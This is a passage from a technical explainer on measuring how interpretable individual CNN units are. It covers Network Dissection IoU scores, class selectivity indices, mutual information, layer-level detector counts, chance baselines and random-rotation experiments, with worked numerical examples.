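| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
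| Raters accept the human label | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Raters accept the Network Dissection label | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The gap is widest in the first layer. Bau and colleagues think this is because Broden has too few colours and textures to describe what most units there respond to. The low ceiling on colour scores may also contribute. In conv5 the result depends heavily on the type of concept. Raters accepted the automatic labels for 75% of object units, compared with 90% for human labels. The figures were 86% and 81% for scenes, and 39% and 96% for textures.

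When people and Network Dissection label a unit differently, neither is necessarily wrong, because both labels may fit the same patches. For one unit in conv4, people wrote "windows" and Network Dissection assigned "chequered". For another, people wrote "horizontal lines" and Network Dissection assigned "crosswalk".

These percentages also exclude units without a valid human description. If they are shares of the remaining units, 71% of 194 is about 138 units, or 54% of the whole layer. In conv1, the same calculation gives about 21 of 96 units, or 22%.

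A more serious limitation is that the raters saw only the regions where each unit responds most, which Network Dissection also uses to choose the label. Their votes are good evidence that the label describes those regions, but provide no evidence about the other 99.5% of the unit's activations.

### Concepts that the vocabulary lacks

Network Dissection can only give a unit a label that is in Broden. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects the corner of a room, a concept that has no label in Broden and is hard to name. Such a unit scores low on every Broden concept, so it looks uninterpretable.

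A unit's concept can also be narrower than any label. A unit for the legs of wooden stools would score poorly on "chair" because its mask would leave out most of every chair. The same problem affects the six lamp units from the hand-labelling study, since each responds to one type of lamp and Network Dissection would score it against all lamps. Suppose that one type makes up a sixth of the 20,000 lamp pixels in the example above, or 3,333. A unit whose 5,000-pixel mask covers all of them, plus 1,667 pixels of other things, scores 3,333 / 21,667 = 0.15. If the type makes up only a twenty-fifth, or 800 pixels, the best possible score is 800 / 24,200 = 0.033, and the unit does not count as a detector even if it marks every pixel of that type. The fixed mask size also makes this unit look less selective than it is, because the other 4,200 pixels in its mask have to come from weaker responses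 to something else.

The opposite error arises because the method keeps only the best label, which can leave out some of what a unit responds to. The project page lists unit 759 in GoogLeNet's layer "inception_4e" as an airplane detector, with an IoU of 0.144, but Zhou and colleagues note that it responds to white ellipsoids as well as jets. Later methods search for logical combinations of labels, which can describe such a unit more fully.

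### Activations below the threshold

Zhou and colleagues chose a tight threshold because they think it brings out the specific concept that distinguishes one unit from another. They tried values from the top 0.25% of activations to the top 4% on AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They found fewer objects with the tightest threshold, while looser ones gave more units general labels such as colours, textures and large regions. Two units that matched paintings and horses at 0.5% both matched the colour brown at a looser threshold.

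La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, also found that looser thresholds favour colours and tighter ones favour objects. They tested 100 randomly chosen units, which *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) identifies as units of a ResNet18. They explain this pattern differently, proposing that a unit recognises different concepts at different levels of activation. If so, a layer that looks uninterpretable at the top 0.5% of activations might be interpretable at lower ones, or the other way round.

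Mask size could explain part of this pattern, since a larger mask raises the maximum possible score for concepts that cover a lot of the dataset. La Rosa and colleagues rejected this explanation because labelled regions for colours and objects have similar average areas, yet the two categories change in opposite ways. Their argument seems incomplete, because the maximum depends on how much of the whole dataset a concept covers, and the average colour in Broden appears in about 120 times as many images as the average object. Mask size less easily explains their finding that the highest activations and an equally large share of the lowest ones produced different mixtures of labels.

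They also tested whether weaker activations affect the network's predictions. They divided the non-zero activations into five ranges by strength and masked one range at a time. Masking the lowest range changed the prediction for 9.7% of images, and masking any one of the others changed it for between 11.6% and 13.8%. Masking the top 0.5% of activations, which Network Dissection examines, changed it for 12.9%. So the activations that the method ignores also affect the network's predictions. Still, the top 0.5% has a large effect for so small a share of the values, which gives some support to starting there.

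Work on other ways of describing units raises the same concern. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which labels units without a hand-annotated set of concepts, reports that its descriptions fit the top 0.1% of images well, but that images sampled from the top 1% and 5% are often only slightly related to the description. Descriptions of colours fit these images better than descriptions of objects. Some of this mismatch comes from the dataset. If fewer than 5% of its images show airplanes, the top 5% for even a perfect airplane unit must include images of other things. *Net2Vec* (2018) proposes judging an explanation by how well it accounts for the whole distribution of a unit's activations, which is a harder test than Network Dissection's.

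### The 2020 version

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) kept the IoU score and the cut-off of 0.04 but replaced Broden's hand-made annotations with labels from a segmentation network, a model trained to label every pixel of an image. They ran it on held-out photographs from Places365, the dataset used to train the VGG-16 network under study. This removes the need for people to annotate each new set of images. It also allowed them to study networks that generate images, because the segmentation network can label the generated images.

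The team counts 1,825 concepts in the expanded list, though the categories they describe add up to 1,823: 335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours. The list no longer includes scenes or textures. Most of the parts are halves of objects, because the team added the top, bottom, left and right half of each object as separate parts. A unit that responds to the upper half of a bed can now get its own label instead of a poor score for "bed".

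They also doubled the mask from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 1%. By the arithmetic above, a concept can now reach an IoU of 0.04 only if it covers between 0.04% and 25% of the pixels. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, even for the same unit. One unit in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 matches airplanes with an IoU of 0.09, although the training labels included airfields, hangars and runways but no airplanes.

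The new labels are less reliable than hand-made ones. The segmentation network has a mean IoU of 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A unit's score may fall because the segmentation network missed an airplane, or rise because both networks misidentified the same white shape as an airplane.

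## How else is a unit's selectivity measured, and do the measures agree?

Network Dissection needs images with labels for the pixels that show each concept. Most image collections have only one label per image, such as "airliner", so researchers also use several measures of how selective a unit is for a class of images. The same unit can score near the top on one of these measures and near the bottom on another.

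### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted an index that neuroscientists use for brain cells. They average a unit's activation map to get one number per image, and then average these numbers over the images in each class. The index compares the highest class average, μ<sub>max</sub>, with the unit's mean response to all other classes, μ<sub>−max</sub>:

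selectivity = (μ<sub>max</sub> − μ<sub>−max</sub>) / (μ<sub>max</sub> + μ<sub>−max</sub>)

Responses after a ReLU are never negative, so the index runs from 0, for a unit with the same average response to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one class. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) chose this index in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* partly because it is differentiable, which let them raise or lower it directly during training.

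A unit can have a selectivity index near 1 even when most of its firings are for classes other than its preferred one. Suppose a unit either fires (1) or doesn't (0), and is tested on 1,000 classes of 50 images each. If it fires for 60% of the images in one class and 1% of the rest, its index is (0.6 − 0.01) / (0.6 + 0.01) = 0.97. It fires for 30 images in its preferred class and about 500 of the 49,950 images in the other classes, so fewer than 6% of its firings are for its preferred class.

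The index also depends on a unit's baseline response. If this unit's response were higher by 1 for every image, the two averages would be 1.6 and 1.01 and the index would fall to 0.23, even though the unit would separate the classes as well as before.

### Precision, hits and false alarms

The precision used in the hand-labelling study can also be measured for a class, as the share of a unit's firings that are for images of that class. The unit's hit rate is the share of the class's images that activate it, and its false-alarm rate is the share of all other images that do. Hit and false-alarm rates come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how well an observer notices a faint signal. The unit above has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, but its precision is only 6% because its preferred class makes up just 0.1% of the images.

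Precision also depends on how far down the ranking a researcher looks; Zhou and colleagues stopped at the top 60 regions. Suppose the example unit's 30 correct firings are its strongest. Its precision among the top 30 images is then 100%, and someone who looks only at those images will miss the 500 false alarms.

To avoid setting a threshold, some researchers use d′, another signal-detection measure. It divides the difference between a unit's mean responses to two groups of images by the spread of responses within the groups. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2025) applies it to 500 images each of faces, places and tools. A high d′ for faces shows that a unit separates faces from places and tools, but the unit might still respond to things that weren't tested, such as cats.

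### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much a unit's response reduces uncertainty about an image's class. It is the entropy of the response minus the response's average entropy once the class is known. An on/off unit can carry at most 1 bit. The table compares the example unit with three others on the same 50,000 images.

| The unit turns on for | Index | Precision | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Information about the class |
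|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of one class, 1% of the rest | 0.97 | 6% | 60% | 1% | 0.003 bits |
| one image of one class | 1 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0.0002 bits |
| every image of one class, no others | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.011 bits |
| every image of 500 classes, no others | 0.33 | 0.2% | 100% | 50% | 1 bit |

The second unit has a perfect index and perfect precision because it almost never fires. The last unit carries nearly 90 times as much information as the perfect detector above it because it splits the classes in half. However, it cannot identify any single class. Morcos and colleagues note that their index has a corresponding limitation, as it is low for a unit with a little information about every class.

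This difference affects conclusions about real networks. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with and without batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training. Batch normalization lowered the units' class selectivity but raised their mutual information with the class, possibly because rescaling keeps units active on more images. Such units can distinguish several classes from the rest but are unlikely to respond to only one class.

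### Scores that arise by chance

The index uses the highest average among many classes, so it can be high for a unit that has learned nothing. Suppose a unit turns on at random for 1% of the 50,000 images. It will turn on for half an image per class on average, but there is about an 80% chance that it turns on for four or more images in at least one of the 1,000 classes. If it turns on for 4 of a class's 50 images, the average for that class is 0.08, compared with about 0.01 for the rest, and the index is 0.78. The random unit would also appear to carry about 0.015 bits of information about the class, five times the true figure for the example unit.

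Researchers can correct for this by shuffling the labels many times and checking how often the shuffled data give an equally high score. *ConceptTracer* (2026), which describes a tool for inspecting neural representations, does this and also corrects for the number of comparisons. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), on models of tabular data, derives the distribution of chance scores mathematically instead. Both score a unit on each concept by the mutual information between the unit and a yes-or-no label for that concept, and define selectivity as one concept's share of the unit's total score. Both papers also warn that a shorter list of concepts gives higher selectivity. For example, if a unit scores 0.03 for lamps and 0.01 for each of seven other concepts, its selectivity for lamps is 0.3. If the list contains only lamps and one of the others, it is 0.75.

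Above-chance selectivity still doesn't show that training produced a detector. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with random weights contain units that count as selective for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Those units responded less to scrambled versions of the objects, so local texture alone doesn't explain the result. A significance test can show that a unit responds differently to a class even if the difference is far too small for the unit to identify that class.

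### Which measures can recognise a wrong description?

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested the measures themselves. They begin with a unit that fires for pets, and six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit fires for the first three. Its precision is perfect for "pet" but also for "animal", because everything that activates it is an animal. Its hit rate is perfect for "pet" but also for "dog", because both dogs activate it. So precision can't rule out a description that is too general, and the hit rate can't rule out one that is too specific. The IoU, calculated here over whole images, is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat". (Oikarinen and colleagues use the concept to predict the unit's response, so they call precision "recall" and the hit rate "precision".)

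They turned this into two tests of 18 measures on units from vision and language models. One test deletes half of a concept's labels at random, and the other doubles the number of labels by adding random images. A measure passes if the score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in each test. Precision never fell when they added labels, and the hit rate fell for only 46% of units when they deleted them. Five measures passed:

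- IoU
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate
- the correlation between activations and labels
- cosine similarity, which is like correlation but doesn't subtract the means
- the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and hit rate over a range of thresholds

Most of the failures involved rare concepts. If nearly all images lack the concept and don't activate the unit, a measure that counts those images as agreement hardly changes when the labels are wrong.

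The class selectivity index was not among the 18, but its numerator, the difference between the two means, failed when labels were missing. The index has the same weakness. If half of the preferred class in the example loses its labels, the mean for the remaining half is still 0.6, and the mean for everything else barely rises. The index therefore drops only from 0.967 to 0.966, slightly less than the test requires.

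Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the measures on units whose concept is known, such as output units trained to recognise one class. They scored how well each measure ranked the correct descriptions above the wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Correlation did best at 0.88, IoU and F1 scored 0.81, and precision scored 0.67. The researchers think measures that use the full range of activations have an advantage because no single threshold suits every unit. They describe their first two tests as a minimum requirement, and cosine similarity passed them despite a known flaw. Its value changes a lot if a constant is added to a unit's activations.

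### Are there object detectors in the hidden layers?

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared six kinds of selectivity measure on a large set of units in AlexNet. The team included Bowers, who had defended local codes for the brain. They used precision, the class selectivity index, Network Dissection, hit and false-alarm rates, people's interpretations of images generated to excite a unit, and localist selectivity. Localist selectivity, the strictest of the six, requires every image of one class to activate the unit more than any image of another class does.

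The measures gave different estimates for the same units, and Gale and colleagues judged that precision and the index made units look much more selective than they were. Even the most selective units had a low hit rate, a high false-alarm rate, or both. None was nearly as selective as the "grandmother cell" units reported in recurrent networks, which process sequences by taking their own earlier state as input. The team also tested units in GoogLeNet and VGG-16, trained on ImageNet or Places365, that other researchers had described as object detectors, and found that these too had low hit rates and high false-alarm rates. Gale and colleagues concluded that image-classification networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

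That conclusion is convincing if a detector has to identify an object by itself, but such units can still be informative. The on/off unit from the worked example would fail as a detector, yet it is 60 times as likely to fire for its preferred class as for any other image. When it fires, the odds are still about 17 to 1 against the image belonging to that class. If a second unit had the same hit and false-alarm rates and made its errors independently, the odds when both fired would be 3.6 to 1 in favour. We would expect poor detectors if a network identifies objects from several units together, as in a sparse or distributed code.

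### Units that track parts and regions

Defenders of Network Dissection can reply that whole-image classification is the wrong test. A unit that detects wheels should fire for bicycles and trucks as well as cars, but not for a car photographed from above. If it were scored as a car detector, it would have many false alarms and misses even if it found every wheel. ImageNet's labels make this worse because they usually identify only one object per picture, even when there are several.

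The reply works for parts, but less well for units that Network Dissection labels with whole objects. Bau and colleagues ran a whole-image test on VGG-16's airplane unit, unit 150, using ImageNet's two airplane classes, airliner and warplane. They counted the unit as active if the highest value in its map exceeded 23.4. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of airplane images that activate it and the share of other images that don't, was 85.6%. This is good evidence that the unit responds to airplanes outside the scene photographs it was trained on. But balanced accuracy gives airplanes half the weight, although they are only two of 1,000 classes. If both rates were 85.6%, then in a set of 50,000 images with 100 airplane images, the unit would be active for 86 of the airplane images and about 7,200 others. Its precision would be just over 1%.

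A fairer test for parts would measure whether the unit responds in the right place. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, propose a hit rate: the share of images containing a concept in which the unit's active region overlaps the concept at all. In the last layer of a ResNet-18, labels made of three concepts did better than single labels on IoU for 99.8% of the 512 units, but single labels did better on Detection Accuracy for 56% of them. So measures that use regions can disagree too. Detection Accuracy doesn't penalise false alarms, though, so a unit that was active everywhere would score 1. When Makinwa and colleagues used it to select the labels, the scores became less closely related to the network's accuracy.

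IoU does penalise false alarms, and a formula in Oikarinen and colleagues' appendix makes it possible to compare it with Gale's measures:

F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)

Network Dissection's cut-off, an IoU of 0.04, is equivalent to an F1 of 0.077. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate and is never lower than the smaller of the two, so at the cut-off at least one of them is 7.7% or less, measured in pixels. For unit 150, whose IoU is 0.09, at least one is 16.5% or less. Network Dissection's own scores therefore support much of what Gale and colleagues found, even when the test is about regions.

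A low IoU doesn't show whether precision or recall is low, and the mask's fixed size can cause the low score. Unit 150's mask covers about 1% of all pixels. If airplanes cover 0.1%, its precision can't exceed 10%, and an IoU of 0.09 means that it marks 91% of the airplane pixels. If airplanes cover 1%, the same IoU means that it marks only 17% of them.

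## How are the scores of all units combined into a figure for a layer?

Network Dissection gives every unit a best label and an IoU score, so a layer of 2,048 units has 2,048 labels, each with a score. To compare layers or networks, researchers reduce these to a single number. They use several methods, which sometimes rank the same networks differently.

### Counting and averaging within one layer

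Let s<sub>k</sub> be the highest IoU that unit k reaches with any concept. For a layer of U units, the usual summaries are:

- total detectors, the number of units for which s<sub>k</sub> exceeds 0.04
- unique detectors, the number of different concepts among the labels of those units
- the ratio of unique detectors, which is their number divided by U
- the mean best IoU, which is the average of s<sub>k</sub> over all U units, including those below the cut-off

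An invented layer of eight units shows how they differ.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best label | dog | dog | dog | lamp | red | sky | stripes | grass |
| IoU | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Five units exceed 0.04, so the layer has five detectors. They match three concepts (dog, lamp and red), which gives a ratio of 3 / 8 = 0.375. The eight scores add up to 0.425, so the mean best IoU is about 0.053.

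In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) count a unit as a detector only if its IoU is above 0.05. By that rule the layer has three detectors, all for dogs, so only one unique detector. Raising the cut-off from 0.04 to 0.05 removes two of the three concepts. The mean best IoU avoids this problem because it has no cut-off, but it does not depend on which concepts the units match. A layer in which all eight units matched dogs with an IoU of 0.053 would have the same mean.

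Real layers also contain many units that match the same concept as another unit. In slides presenting their method, Bau and colleagues report 81 object detectors among the 256 conv5 units of an AlexNet trained on Places365. These detectors match only 40 different objects, about two units per object. For instance, units 144 and 200 both match mountains, with IoUs of 0.13 and 0.11. The ratio of different objects to units is 40 / 256, or 0.16.

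### Averaging class selectivity across layers

Leavitt and Morcos needed one figure for a whole network, because they wanted to raise or lower its class selectivity during training. Leavitt and Morcos average the class selectivity index, SI, within each layer first and then average the results across layers:

μ<sub>SI</sub> = (1/L) Σ<sub>l</sub> (1/U<sub>l</sub>) Σ<sub>u</sub> SI<sub>l,u</sub>

L is the number of convolutional layers and U<sub>l</sub> is the number of units in layer l. The output layer is excluded because its units must be selective for classes for the network to classify correctly.

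The order of averaging matters because deeper layers usually have more units. Suppose an early layer has 64 units with a mean index of 0.2, and a late layer has 512 units with a mean of 0.6. Averaging within layers first gives (0.2 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.4. Averaging over all 576 units at once gives 0.56, because the late layer contains 89% of them. If the late layer had 1,024 units with the same mean index, the average over all units would rise to 0.58, while the average of the layer means would stay at 0.4.

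Averaging within layers first makes a unit in the small layer count eight times as much as a unit in the large one. The result describes a typical layer, whereas averaging over all units at once describes a typical unit. Either figure is valid, but a comparison between networks should use the same one throughout. Units that never respond lower both figures, even though they play no part in the network. This is because Leavitt and Morcos add a tiny constant to the index's denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which gives these units an index of 0.

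### What the counts showed in 2017 and 2018

Bau and colleagues mostly compared networks by the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer. In 2017 they found the most in ResNet, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The longer follow-up added DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. DenseNet ranked between ResNet and VGG.

Zhou and colleagues report that VGG moves into first place if the count is divided by the number of units. They prefer the plain count because it better reflects how many different concepts a layer covers, though they concede that it may favour large networks. But the ratio favours small ones. The last layer of ResNet-152 has 2,048 units and Broden has 1,197 concepts, so the ratio could not exceed about 0.58 even if the layer had a detector for every concept. VGG-16's last layer has 512 units, so its ratio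 could reach 1.

Depth can't explain the whole ranking, although Zhou and colleagues suggest that deeper networks are more interpretable. GoogLeNet is deeper than VGG-16 but has fewer unique detectors. Width can't explain the ranking either, since GoogLeNet's last layer has 1,024 units, twice as many as VGG-16's. Comparing these networks can't isolate the cause because their architectures differ in too many ways.

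Comparisons that keep the architecture fixed are easier to interpret. Networks trained on Places had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, and Bau and colleagues rank Places365 above Places205. They think training on scenes encourages object detectors because one scene contains many objects. Networks trained on tasks without human labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had fewer unique detectors than networks trained on Places or ImageNet.

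Bau and colleagues also retrained AlexNet on Places205 under different conditions. Three runs that started from different random weights all reached an accuracy of about 50.0% and had similar numbers of total and unique detectors. Differences found in the other comparisons are therefore less likely to be due to the starting weights. When they removed dropout, a technique that turns off randomly chosen units at each training step, from the layers after conv5, accuracy fell to 49.2%. The network also had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors. A single count would partly hide this change, because the gains in one category offset the losses in the other. Batch normalization reduced the number of detectors considerably.

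The counts for a layer can stay nearly the same even when individual units change what they detect. Frankle and Bau repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights of a ResNet-50, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. They did this with three different sets of starting weights and examined 2,048 units in each network. The numbers of detectors and of unique concepts barely fell until more than 90% of the weights were gone, about when accuracy also began to drop. But after 89% of the weights were gone, only about 80% of the original detectors were still detectors, and about 70% of those kept their concept, so only about 56% of the original detectors had the same label as before. Since the total number of detectors had barely changed, other units must have become detectors.

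### Do wider layers have more detectors?

To test the effect of width, Bau and colleagues increased AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 units and trained the network on Places365. Its accuracy was half a percentage point lower than the standard network's, but it had many more detectors and many more unique detectors. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of unique concepts.

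In the first step of this experiment, the team changed the width and also replaced AlexNet's fully connected layers, which combine all positions of the image, with an average of each unit's map before the final prediction. This connects each unit more directly to the output, which could itself encourage units to match concepts. The steps from 768 to 2,048 units therefore isolate the effect of width better.

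Bau and colleagues suggest that the plateau may occur because AlexNet cannot separate more concepts or because recognising scenes does not require more. To illustrate the second explanation, suppose that only 50 objects are useful for the task (a number chosen to fit the real layer) and that each object detector is equally likely to match any of them. Then 81 detectors would match about 40 different objects, as in the real layer. Tripling the detectors to 243 would raise this to almost 50 objects, and further units could add only duplicates.

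In this model, the total number of detectors rises in proportion to the width, while the number of unique detectors stays the same. If AlexNet were instead unable to separate more concepts, the extra units might match no concept. Researchers who study width should therefore report both counts.

### Do networks with more detectors classify better?

Bau and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of each network's last convolutional layer to recognise 40 human actions, such as fishing or gardening. Networks with more unique object detectors in that layer tended to do better. Zhou and colleagues found the same on three other collections, two of scenes and one of objects.

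This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the networks fall into two clusters. Those trained with human labels have both more object detectors and higher accuracy than those trained without. This difference produces a positive correlation even if the number of detectors is unrelated to accuracy within each cluster. The best network for recognising actions was a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, although the version trained on Places365 had more unique object detectors. Bau and colleagues think the kind of concept matters as well as the number.

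A stronger test is to change the concepts and see whether accuracy changes too. Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) did this in *Concept-Monitor* by adding a term to the training objective that rewards a layer for covering many concepts. They matched units to words with CLIP-Dissect rather than by IoU. They then represented units and words as points in one space and measured the average distance from each word to its nearest unit. A smaller average distance means the layer covers the vocabulary better.

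| Network, trained on part of Places365 | Interpretable units | Distance to concepts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 106 | 0.39 | 47.5% |
| ResNet-18, with the added term | 148 | 0.36 | 48.3% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 544 | 0.31 | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50, with the added term | 361 | 0.27 | 49.3% |

In ResNet-50, the number of interpretable units fell by a third while coverage, a measure of variety, improved. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that the added term had made the network less interpretable. Accuracy rose by less than a point in ResNet-18, and in ResNet-50 the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. Better coverage may improve accuracy a little, but these results don't suggest that accuracy depends heavily on it.

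### How many detectors would there be by chance?

Network Dissection picks the highest-scoring of 1,197 concepts for each unit, so chance can raise its scores, as it can raise the class selectivity index. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) object in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* that the method often reports small positive IoUs without testing whether they could be due to chance.

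A rough calculation suggests that luck alone rarely produces a detector. If a mask covers 0.5% of all pixels, scattered at random, its expected IoU with any concept is at most 0.005, an eighth of the cut-off. Real masks form patches, which makes lucky matches more likely. In the extreme case, a mask consists of whole images. Broden has 468 scenes with 38 images each on average, or about 17,800 images, so a unit that responded to a random 0.5% of them would mark 89. To count as a detector for a typical scene, it would have to mark at least five of that scene's 38 images, but on average it would mark 0.2. The probability that it would mark enough images for at least one of the 468 scenes is less than 1 in 1,000.

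Other measures offer less protection against high scores that arise by chance. Bykov and colleagues score a unit by the probability that a random image of a concept activates it more than a random image without the concept does. This is the same area-under-the-curve measure that Quian Quiroga's team used for the Aniston cell. They use 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with 50 in each of 1,000 classes. If a unit responds at random, its score for one class varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so its best score among 1,000 classes is typically about 0.63. Averaging over a layer doesn't remove this bias, so if every unit in the layer responded at random, the mean best score would still be about 0.63.

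Bykov and colleagues also give each label a p-value, the probability that a unit unrelated to the concept would score at least as far from 0.5. A score of 0.63 for a class of 50 images has a p-value of about 0.001, but chance could easily produce such a score as the best of 1,000. Their list has 1,473 concepts, including 473 broader categories such as "truck". To keep the risk of any false match for a unit at 5%, a simple correction would require a p-value below about 0.00003. Some units score far higher than chance would explain. For example, one in a ResNet-18 scores 0.96 for a label that combines recreational vehicles, trailer trucks and garbage trucks.

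Random responses are too weak a baseline, because untrained networks also contain selective units. An untrained unit that happened to respond to bright, smooth areas would overlap with the sky in many photographs, and a significance test would not rule out the match, because the overlap is real. To measure what training contributed, researchers need to count the detectors in an untrained network of the same architecture and width. If an untrained copy of the eight-unit layer also had a unit for red, only the dog and lamp detectors would be evidence of learning.

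Bau and colleagues list an AlexNet with random weights among the networks they tested, but they do not discuss how it compares. In their snapshots of AlexNet during training, detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through Places205. This is indirect evidence that training produces such detectors, but it leaves open how many colour and texture detectors were there from the start.

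A count of colour detectors is hard to interpret without a baseline, because units can match concepts even when no weight has a trained value. Khan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, removed 40% of its weights, and reset the rest to their random starting values. They repeated this in eight stages. The share of interpretable units rose as they removed more weights, although every remaining weight was random. Many of the new units matched simple concepts such as colours. The resulting network is not a true untrained baseline, however, since training determined which weights to remove.

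### What the counts leave out

A count of detectors includes at most one concept per unit. Suppose unit 1 in the eight-unit layer also overlaps with cars, with an IoU of 0.11. Its best label is still "dog", so the layer still has five detectors and three unique detectors. The count also misses concepts that several units share. If the sky covers 15% of all pixels, a unit whose mask lies entirely inside it scores 0.5 / 15 = 0.033 and is not counted as a detector. Two such units that cover different parts of the sky would score 0.067 with their masks combined, but Network Dissection never combines masks. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't identify groups of units that jointly represent a concept.

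Eastwood and Williams calculate two scores from each unit's importance for predicting each concept. The disentanglement score falls if a unit matters for several concepts, and the completeness score falls if a concept depends on several units.

IoUs can illustrate the difference if they stand in for predictive importance, which they do not measure. The example vocabulary has seven concepts, the six in the table plus "car", and all IoUs not mentioned are set to 0.

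| | Original layer | Unit 1 also matches cars |
|---|---|---|
| Total detectors | 5 | 5 |
| Unique detectors | 3 | 3 |
| Disentanglement of unit 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Disentanglement of the layer | 1 | 0.85 |
| Completeness for "dog" | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Adding "car" to unit 1 lowers its disentanglement but doesn't change either count. Having three dog units lowers the completeness score for "dog", while two of the three add nothing to the unique count.

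These scores do not measure how accurately the factors can be predicted from the code, so Eastwood and Williams report prediction error separately. Suppose a code has two units for two factors, a and b, with one unit storing a + b and the other a − b. Half the sum of the units gives a, and half their difference gives b, so a linear predictor recovers both perfectly. Yet each unit matters equally for each factor, so disentanglement and completeness are both 0. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, use linearly mixed codes like this one to argue for also measuring how complex a predictor has to be to extract the factors, a property they call explicitness. A layer with few detectors may likewise contain information about many concepts in a form that later layers can easily use.

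The scores are hard to apply to photographs, which come without a list of independent factors. Network Dissection needs no predictor and gives a definite label that anyone can check against images. This is probably why researchers use it more readily on large image networks.

The size of a layer complicates both approaches. Eastwood and colleagues trained networks to compress photographs of a robot arm, which vary in seven known factors, into codes of different lengths. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score for how well a predictor could recover the factors rose from 0.75 with five units to 0.99 with ten. Explicitness rose from 0.72 with ten units to 0.93 with 500. They therefore report size as a separate score, the number of factors divided by the number of units, so that readers can see how the other scores change with the length of the code. Reporting size separately would also make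 detector counts easier to interpret, since a ratio of 0.375 could mean 3 concepts in 8 units or 192 in 512.

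## Are a network's own units more interpretable than random directions?

Whenever we count detectors, we assume that units are the right things to count. But we can also measure a layer's activations along any other direction. If random directions matched concepts such as lamps and dogs as well as units do, we would learn little about how the network represents images by labelling its units.

Szegedy, Zaremba, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) reported "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of them. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole.

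"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) compared single units with random directions in AlexNet and in networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For a single unit, Szegedy et al. searched a set of images for those that activated it most. For a random direction, they gave every unit in the layer a random weight and searched for the images with the highest weighted sum of activations. By eye, the images in each set seemed to share a theme, such as a certain stroke or kind of object.

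This comparison produces no score, and people easily find a theme in a handful of pictures. It also uses only the images that activate each direction most strongly. Network Dissection made it possible to repeat the comparison with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and a whole dataset.

### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues considered two hypotheses. The first, their default because of Szegedy's result, is that interpretable concepts appear in most directions, so units match concepts only because any direction would. The second is that such matches are unusual, and that training converges to a special set of axes that aligns individual units with concepts.

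To decide between them, the team rotated the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places205. They drew a 256 by 256 rotation matrix Q at random, with every rotation equally likely. At each position in the image, Q turns the 256 activations into 256 new numbers, each a weighted sum of the old ones. Q preserves the distances between activation vectors, so the rotated layer contains the same information. The team then ran Network Dissection on the new maps as if they were units.

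The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original layer. If the first hypothesis were true, it would have matched about as many concepts, though different ones.

The team also tried partial rotations, Q<sup>α</sup>, where α runs from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation), and found that the number of unique detectors fell as α rose. A rotation in 256 dimensions turns the space by some angle in each of 128 separate planes, and Q<sup>α</sup> turns it by the fraction α of each angle. For a random Q these angles are spread evenly, so the weight of the original unit in each rotated one is about sin(απ) / (απ), which is 0.90 at α = 0.25, 0.64 at α = 0.5 and 0 at α = 1.

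In the longer follow-up, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on an AlexNet trained on Places365 and another trained on ImageNet. Both networks lost detectors, but the Places365 network lost more, which the researchers attribute to it having started with more.

### Why the network can still classify

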